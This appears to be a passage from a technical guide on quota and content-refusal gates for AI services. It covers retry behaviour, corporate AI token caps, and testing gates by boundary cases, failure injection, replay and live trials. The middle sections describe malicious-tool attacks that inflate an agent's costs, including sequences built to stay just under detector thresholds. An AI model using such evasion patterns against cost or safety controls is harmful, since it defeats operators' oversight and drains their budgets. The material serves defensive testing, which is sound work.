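### Messages, reset times and appeals

A user who doesn't know why the gate refused a request can't tell whether to wait or reword it. If the quota has run out, waiting will help but rewording won't. Waiting doesn't help with a content refusal, though rewording may get a wrongly flagged request through.

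Web services return a numerical status code with each response, and 429 means "too many requests". OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* explains that this code can mean a temporary rate limit, an empty prepaid balance or a spending limit. In *429 errors*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complained that the company's advice to retry made no sense for someone who had run out of credit. OpenAI's *Error codes* now lists a separate code for an empty balance, so programs should read that code as well as the 429.

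A gate should distinguish at least these cases:

| Reason for refusal | Should software retry? | What the message should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Requests arriving too fast | Yes, after the stated wait | The wait in seconds |
| Quota used up | Not before the reset | The reset time and how to ask for more |
| Content refused | No | The general reason and how to request a review |
| Service overloaded | Yes, after a longer, random wait | That the user's allowance isn't the problem |

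A sliding window has no single reset time, but the gate can calculate when enough earlier use will leave the window to admit the request. Users also need to know the limit itself. In July 2025, some subscribers paying $200 a month for Anthropic's coding tool were blocked after a handful of requests, with no announcement of a change. The Decoder's *Anthropic appears to tighten the usage limits for Claude code* adds that the limits already varied with server load, which made them confusing.

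Mixing up the two kinds of refusal can also harm innocent users. If a program treats a content refusal as a temporary error and resends the same text twice, one false flag becomes three. The gate should therefore count identical copies as one flag.

Support staff or a manager can decide whether to raise a quota, but a content appeal needs a reviewer who is allowed to read the request and can judge the risk. If users appealed 2% of the hypothetical assistant's 2,500 daily false flags and each review took five minutes, the reviews would take about four hours a day. A successful content appeal should remove the flag from the account's tally.

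### How automatic retries worsen an overload

Programs often resend a failed request automatically. This helps with a brief fault, but during an overload every refusal can create more traffic.

Suppose the assistant's servers can handle 20 requests a second and 25 new ones arrive each second. Without retries, five fail each second. If programs try each request up to three times, and every attempt has the same chance of success, the servers can still complete only 20 requests a second, so five of every 25 must fail all three attempts. Each attempt then fails with a probability of about 58%, because 0.58 cubed is roughly 5/25. At that failure rate, the servers receive about 48 attempts a second to complete 20 requests. Retries nearly double the traffic without increasing the number of requests completed. If refusing a request also takes server time, fewer are completed than without retries.

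Retries multiply when both a client library and the application make them. The documentation for eCourtDate's chatbots warns that two common client libraries retry automatically before an error reaches the application's own retry code. If the library makes three attempts and the application calls it five times, one request can become 15. The documentation suggests turning off the library's retries when the application has its own.

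Its sample code makes at most five attempts, waits for the time the server specifies plus a random delay that can grow with each attempt, and gives up immediately if the quota has run out. The random delay keeps programs from all retrying at the same moment. A daily quota that resets for everyone at midnight can cause a similar rush, which the operator can avoid by giving accounts different reset times.

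OpenAI sends a recommended wait time for temporary rate limits and overloads, and warns that it doesn't mean a retry will fix a quota or billing error. If a gate sent a wait time with every refusal, programs would keep retrying even when waiting couldn't help.

### The debate over token caps at work

Companies that pay for their employees' AI use face similar choices. Citing people with knowledge of the change, Gurman reports in *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending* that Apple lowered the daily cap for some engineers from $300 to $200 in October 2026. Apple planned to go as low as $100 for some engineering teams and had considered $25 for some other staff. Employees who need more can ask senior leadership for an exemption. Apple declined to comment.

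Earlier in the year, many technology companies had encouraged employees to use as many tokens as possible. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 didn't use $250,000 worth of tokens, according to WTOP News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that process those tokens, so he has a financial interest in higher use. Apple's $200 daily cap would allow $50,000 over 250 working days, a fifth of Huang's figure.

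Supporters of caps point to bills that grew faster than the benefits. The Indian Express' *Tech workers maxed out their AI use* reports that Uber used up its projected AI spending for the year in four months, and that its chief operating officer said the company could not yet link that spending to more useful features. Caps may also make people choose their tasks more carefully. In Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*, the marketing agency Roast said its cap had stopped some staff from using AI for repetitive work that other software might do better.

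Critics worry that caps discourage experiments before anyone knows which uses are worthwhile. Some also argue that companies should experiment now because AI may never be this cheap again. Caps can also affect morale, and some Apple employees saw the cuts as a sign of possible layoffs. Sending simple work to cheaper models may save money without stopping anyone from using AI. Amazon has relied on guidance, telling its engineers that when work doesn't benefit from AI, that is "a finding, not a failing", according to ITPro's *Apple set to cap employee AI use amid rising costs*.

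Caps of this size may not affect most people. Some Apple employees told Gurman that few workers had used their full $300, so the savings are unclear. Willison (2026), a software developer, calculated that an Uber engineer who uses two tools can spend $36,000 a year under the company's cap, about 11% of the median pay package there. His own heavy use would have stayed within that cap.

None of these reports compares what employees produced before and after a cap, so the claims about creativity and discipline are mostly opinion. The case for a high cap doesn't depend on those claims, because a limit that almost nobody reaches will still stop an agent that loops overnight. A cap of $25 a day is harder to justify, since it could stop ordinary work that is worth more than it costs.

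Some advertising agencies review an employee's work before deciding whether to raise the limit. At Brainlabs, employees who reach their limit show their output to their department head, who moves them to a higher tier if the work is good. PMG limits staff to $50 a day, and people who reach the limit more than once can get a larger budget or advice on using other models. Such reviews take managers' time, so they make more sense at a company where only a few people reach the limit.

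## Testing the gate and watching it in use

An operator can test a gate in six stages, starting with cases that have one correct answer and ending with real users. The early tests need few resources and expose bugs that would distort later results.

| Test | What to measure | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Exact boundary cases | Decisions that differ from the written rule | Any difference |
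| Simultaneous calls near the limit | Largest overshoot | More than the design allows |
| Loss of the counter | Uncounted spending, harmless requests refused | A crash, or the wrong default |
| Loss of the classifier | Share of requests with no verdict | Missing verdicts recorded as safe |
| Replay of recorded traffic | Loss before the stop, wrong refusals by level of use, misses per account | Late stops, or refusals concentrated on a few honest users |
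| Live trial | The same, plus retries and complaints | Results much worse than in replay |

### Exact cases and simultaneous calls

A quota check compares numbers, so its decisions should match the rule every time. With the illustrative $20 cap, a gate that reserves money in advance should admit a call that could bring the total to exactly $20 and refuse one that could bring it to $20.01. Other cases worth testing are a classifier score exactly at the threshold, a call that starts before the midnight reset and ends after it, and an account whose limit is zero or blank. If software stores dollars as binary fractions, the total can be slightly off after a thousand two-cent charges, so the counter should use whole numbers of a small unit, such as millionths of a dollar.

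The tests must include requests that the gate should admit, because a gate that refuses everything never overshoots. In one of Khan's tests, the estimated cost of a single call was about six times the cap. The program refused the call in all 30 trials and so recorded no overshoot.

The operator can test simultaneous calls by reusing the example of an account with $1 left that starts 50 calls costing up to $0.40 each. A strict counter should admit two at first and never let spending exceed $1. If the servers keep local copies of the counter, the operator should calculate the expected overshoot beforehand and treat anything larger as a bug. The calls should go through several servers and vary in number and timing. The operator can test the flag tally with a similar burst of harmful requests. No answer should leave the gate after the account's third flag.

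It also helps to record which calls the gate admitted. When Khan ran four helper agents at once on a shared budget of five cents, they spent four cents, but one agent made 11 calls and another made 2. The cap worked, but a task that needed all four agents might not have finished.

### Losing the counter

To test how the gate handles a counter failure, the operator stops the usage counter while traffic is running, then slows it down, then makes it return blank or malformed data. Each time, the gate should fail open or closed, according to its chosen default.

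An outage at Google Cloud in June 2025 shows why gate tests should include malformed data. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, Google had added new quota checks to the system that handles requests to its services. Google released the code region by region, but the checks never ran during the rollout because only a policy change could trigger them. When a policy with blank fields arrived, the code couldn't handle the error and crashed repeatedly. The outage affected companies including OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare.

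The failure was global because the faulty policy data spread around the world "within seconds", according to Google's report (quoted in Willison, 2025). The code had been released gradually and had been in place for two weeks, but this gave no protection against a bad setting. An operator should introduce new limits as gradually as new code, and check that each one refuses a test request before applying it to customers.

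The operator should also test recovery by restarting the counter under full traffic and timing the return to normal. Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and rolled out a fix after 40, but the systems then restarted without random delays and overloaded the infrastructure they depended on. Clearing the overload took another two hours and 40 minutes.

A gate that fails open needs to record the requests it lets through unchecked. *Rate limit*, a documentation page for Envoy, a widely used program that routes network traffic, lists one counter for errors in reaching the limit service and another for requests allowed despite such an error. In the test, the second counter should match the number of requests the gate admitted while the usage counter was down.

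### Losing the classifier

The operator can test how the gate handles missing verdicts by cutting off the classifier, delaying its replies beyond the time limit, and lowering its token limit until it returns empty replies. The operator needs to measure the share of requests with no verdict separately for harmless and harmful test prompts, since harmful ones can take more tokens to score. If 0.1% of the invented assistant's requests had no verdict, that would be 500 requests a day, which could include all 50 of the day's harmful ones.

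The test should also check that the gate applied the right default to each missing verdict. If the gate recorded a missing verdict as a score of zero, it treated unchecked content as safe.

### Replaying recorded traffic

In a replay, the operator runs recorded requests through the gate without calling the model. Replaying harmless requests reveals wrong refusals, and replaying abusive ones shows how much an attacker would spend, or how many harmful answers an account would get, before the gate stopped the abuse. The operator should break down wrong refusals by level of use, because an overall rate can hide a much higher rate for heavy accounts. In the illustrative example, the overall rate is 1.5%, but the rate for heavy accounts is about 5%.

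Zhang and colleagues, who measured the cost of malicious tools, provide a detailed example. They placed four controls between an agent and its next model call and tested three settings:

| Control | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Prompt tokens per call | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Growth since the previous prompt, in tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
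| Growth as a multiple of the first prompt | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Consecutive turns with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Total tool calls | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Spending | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The growth detector fires if a prompt exceeds either growth limit, but the limit expressed as a multiple applies only when the prompt has grown by more than 2,000 tokens. There was also a limit on tool calls per turn.

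The controls stopped all 41 recorded attacks in which costs recurred over several calls, under each of the three settings. But the growth detector fired first in 40 of them and the prompt-size limit in the other, so the result provides almost no evidence about the limits on tool calls and spending.

To separate the controls, the researchers took one attack of each of six types and removed one control at a time from the moderate setting. Removing the limit on prompt size, tool calls or spending changed nothing. Removing the growth detector made five of the six attacks much more expensive:

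| Attack | Cost with all controls | Cost without the growth detector |
|---|---|---|
| Large replies of constant size | $0.022 | $0.151 |
| Replies that change format and size | $0.024 | $0.100 |
| Several tools that refer to one another | $0.128 | $0.128 |
| Small replies that later grow | $0.020 | $0.128 |
| Requests for long answers | $0.010 | $0.114 |
| Replies adjusted to stay below a guessed limit | $0.008 | $0.117 |

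With every control in place, the attack that used several tools still cost $0.128, which exceeded the $0.10 spending limit. The controls act between calls, so they can't reduce the cost of the call that triggers them. A count of stopped attacks doesn't show this overshoot, so the operator should also measure how much each attack cost before it was stopped.

To measure false alarms, Zhang and colleagues ran 210 harmless scenarios on each of five combinations of provider and model. The moderate growth detector fired in 2 of the 1,050 runs. Both had very short first prompts, so ordinary growth looked large. The researchers removed both false alarms by treating every first prompt as at least 768 tokens long, but the average attack then reached 5.1% of its full cost before it was stopped, up from 4.1%. They made this change after seeing the errors, and a minimum of 512 tokens hadn't removed both,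 so the corrected version still needs a test on new data.

A plain ceiling of 20,000 tokens didn't fire on any of the 1,050 harmless executions either. It stopped all six attacks, but only after an average of 4.7 calls and 26.1% of the cost, whereas the corrected growth detector needed 2.3 calls. An operator should therefore use a detector to stop most attacks early and keep a fixed ceiling for the ones it misses.

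### Attacks designed around the limits

Replaying recorded sessions can't show how attackers or harmless users would react to the gate. A real attacker who notices that an agent has stopped can send smaller replies next time, but a recorded attacker sends the same replies in every test. This applies even to the attack that adjusts its replies, because the recording contains only the adjustments it made in the original session. Similarly, replay can show that the gate would wrongly refuse a developer, but not whether the developer would then retry, reword the request or cancel the subscription.

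Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this by constructing seven sequences with full knowledge of the moderate limits. In one, each prompt grew by 9,999 tokens, just below the growth limit, and the first prompt was long enough to keep the multiple below three. The growth detector never fired. The prompt-size limit stopped the sequence at the third call, after $0.103 had been spent. When they removed that limit, the spending limit stopped the sequence at the same call.

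Other sequences grew slowly over many calls to test the limit on tool calls, and one used long answers to test the spending limit. That one cost the most, at $0.105. Together the seven sequences triggered every control, which the recorded attacks had not done. They also show roughly what an attacker gains by staying just below the growth limit.

These sequences were also fixed in advance, and each covers only one session. Someone who keeps every session near $0.10 could run about 200 sessions before reaching the illustrative $20 account cap. To learn how attackers adapt, an operator needs people who repeatedly try to get past the working gate. Six informed testers did this for two months with the monitor that Brown and colleagues built.

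### How little a clean result proves

If a gate makes errors at a rate *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, and it gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate after a test with no errors.

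With the study's main model, the growth detector fired on none of the 210 harmless scenarios. Its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3/210, or 1.4%. If the example assistant had 50,000 conversations a day, the detector would interrupt about 700 of them at that rate. To lower the upper bound to 0.1%, the operator would need about 3,000 harmless trials without a false alarm.

Repeating a test doesn't always add independent trials. Running the 41 attacks under three settings gives 123 evaluations but still only 41 separate attacks, so the upper bound is about 7%. Khan's repeated runs at a model's most predictable setting may count as only one trial, which would leave an upper bound of 95%. The 160 runs with more varied output lower it to about 1.9%.

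These bounds also hold only if the test cases resemble real traffic. The harmless executions averaged only about three model calls, so they provide little evidence about agents that work for hours. A bound based on recorded attacks doesn't apply to a new kind of attack.

### Live trials

A live trial can begin in shadow mode, in which the gate records its decisions but doesn't enforce them. Envoy Gateway's *RateLimit Observability* lists a separate counter for requests evaluated this way. The old limits should stay in force during the trial, because limits in shadow mode don't block any requests.

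The operator can then enforce the new limit on a small random group of accounts and compare them with the rest. The operator should randomize by account rather than by request, because a cap applies to an account's total usage. This comparison can show how users respond to refusals, which replay and shadow mode cannot.

Zhang and colleagues ran 25 live attack sessions with five types of attack and five combinations of provider and model. Their controls stopped 23 before the next model call. In the other two, the provider rejected an oversized request before it reached the controls, so those sessions didn't test the controls. In a separate setup, the controls blocked all 10 attack sessions and allowed all 20 harmless tasks to finish. With only 20 harmless tasks, the upper bound on the rate of wrong refusals is still about 14%. The controls took a median of 0.03 milliseconds per session, which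 is too short a delay to justify leaving them out.

Live tests can also reveal spending over the limit. In five further sessions with a spending limit of $0.006, the average cost before the stop was $0.0082, about a third over the limit.

### What to log

Of the 80 recordings that Zhang and colleagues had kept, 28 contained only summaries, with no record of individual turns, and so were useless for replay. A gate should log each decision separately, with:

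- the account and run, the counter before the call, the limit, the reservation and the final cost
- the score and the threshold, or the reason there was no score
- every rule that would have refused the request
- the versions of the guarded model, the classifier, the tokenizer, the price list and the limits

If the log records only the first rule that fired, the operator can miss overlaps like the one in the constructed attack, where the third call exceeded both the prompt-size and spending limits. The operator needs the scores of both admitted and refused requests to calculate what a different threshold would have done. Recording versions helps explain sudden changes, such as cost estimates that become too low after a tokenizer update.

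Most of these entries don't require the text of the request. To protect privacy, the operator can keep the text only for a small sample that people will label, and delete it soon afterwards.

The log should count quota refusals and content refusals separately, because a combined total can hide a problem. The invented assistant has 5,000 quota refusals and 2,500 false flags a day. If a price cut prevented 2,000 of the quota refusals while a classifier update added 2,000 false flags, the total would stay at 7,500. The two rates also have different denominators, because the gate scores few of the requests it refuses for being over quota.

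Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that a blocked prompt returns an error with the code 400, while a withheld answer returns the usual success code, 200, with a note that the filter stopped it. If a program asks for several answers at once, the filter may withhold only one of them. An operator who counts only errors would miss every withheld answer.

### When to review a limit

| Limit | Reasons to review it |
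|---|---|
| Spending cap | Prices or models change, more honest accounts come close to it, or the counter disagrees with the provider's bill |
| Tool calls or spending per run | Harmless runs stop unfinished, or agents take on longer tasks |
| Prompt size or growth | A new tool returns longer results, or harmless runs trigger the detector |
| Score threshold | The classifier or guarded model changes, scores drift, or reviewers overturn more refusals |
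| Flag tally | It stops more harmless accounts, or the false-flag rate changes |
| Default for a missing score | More requests get no verdict, or agents gain actions that are hard to undo |

Some of these signs appear before the gate refuses anyone. Envoy Gateway counts allowed requests that came close to the limit, which gives the operator time to contact a growing customer or look into a suspicious account. A fixed review date is still useful because gradual changes may never set off an alarm.

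A limit that hasn't been triggered for months may be well chosen or broken. To find out, the operator can have a test account exceed a very low limit every day and set up an alert that goes off if the gate lets the account continue.
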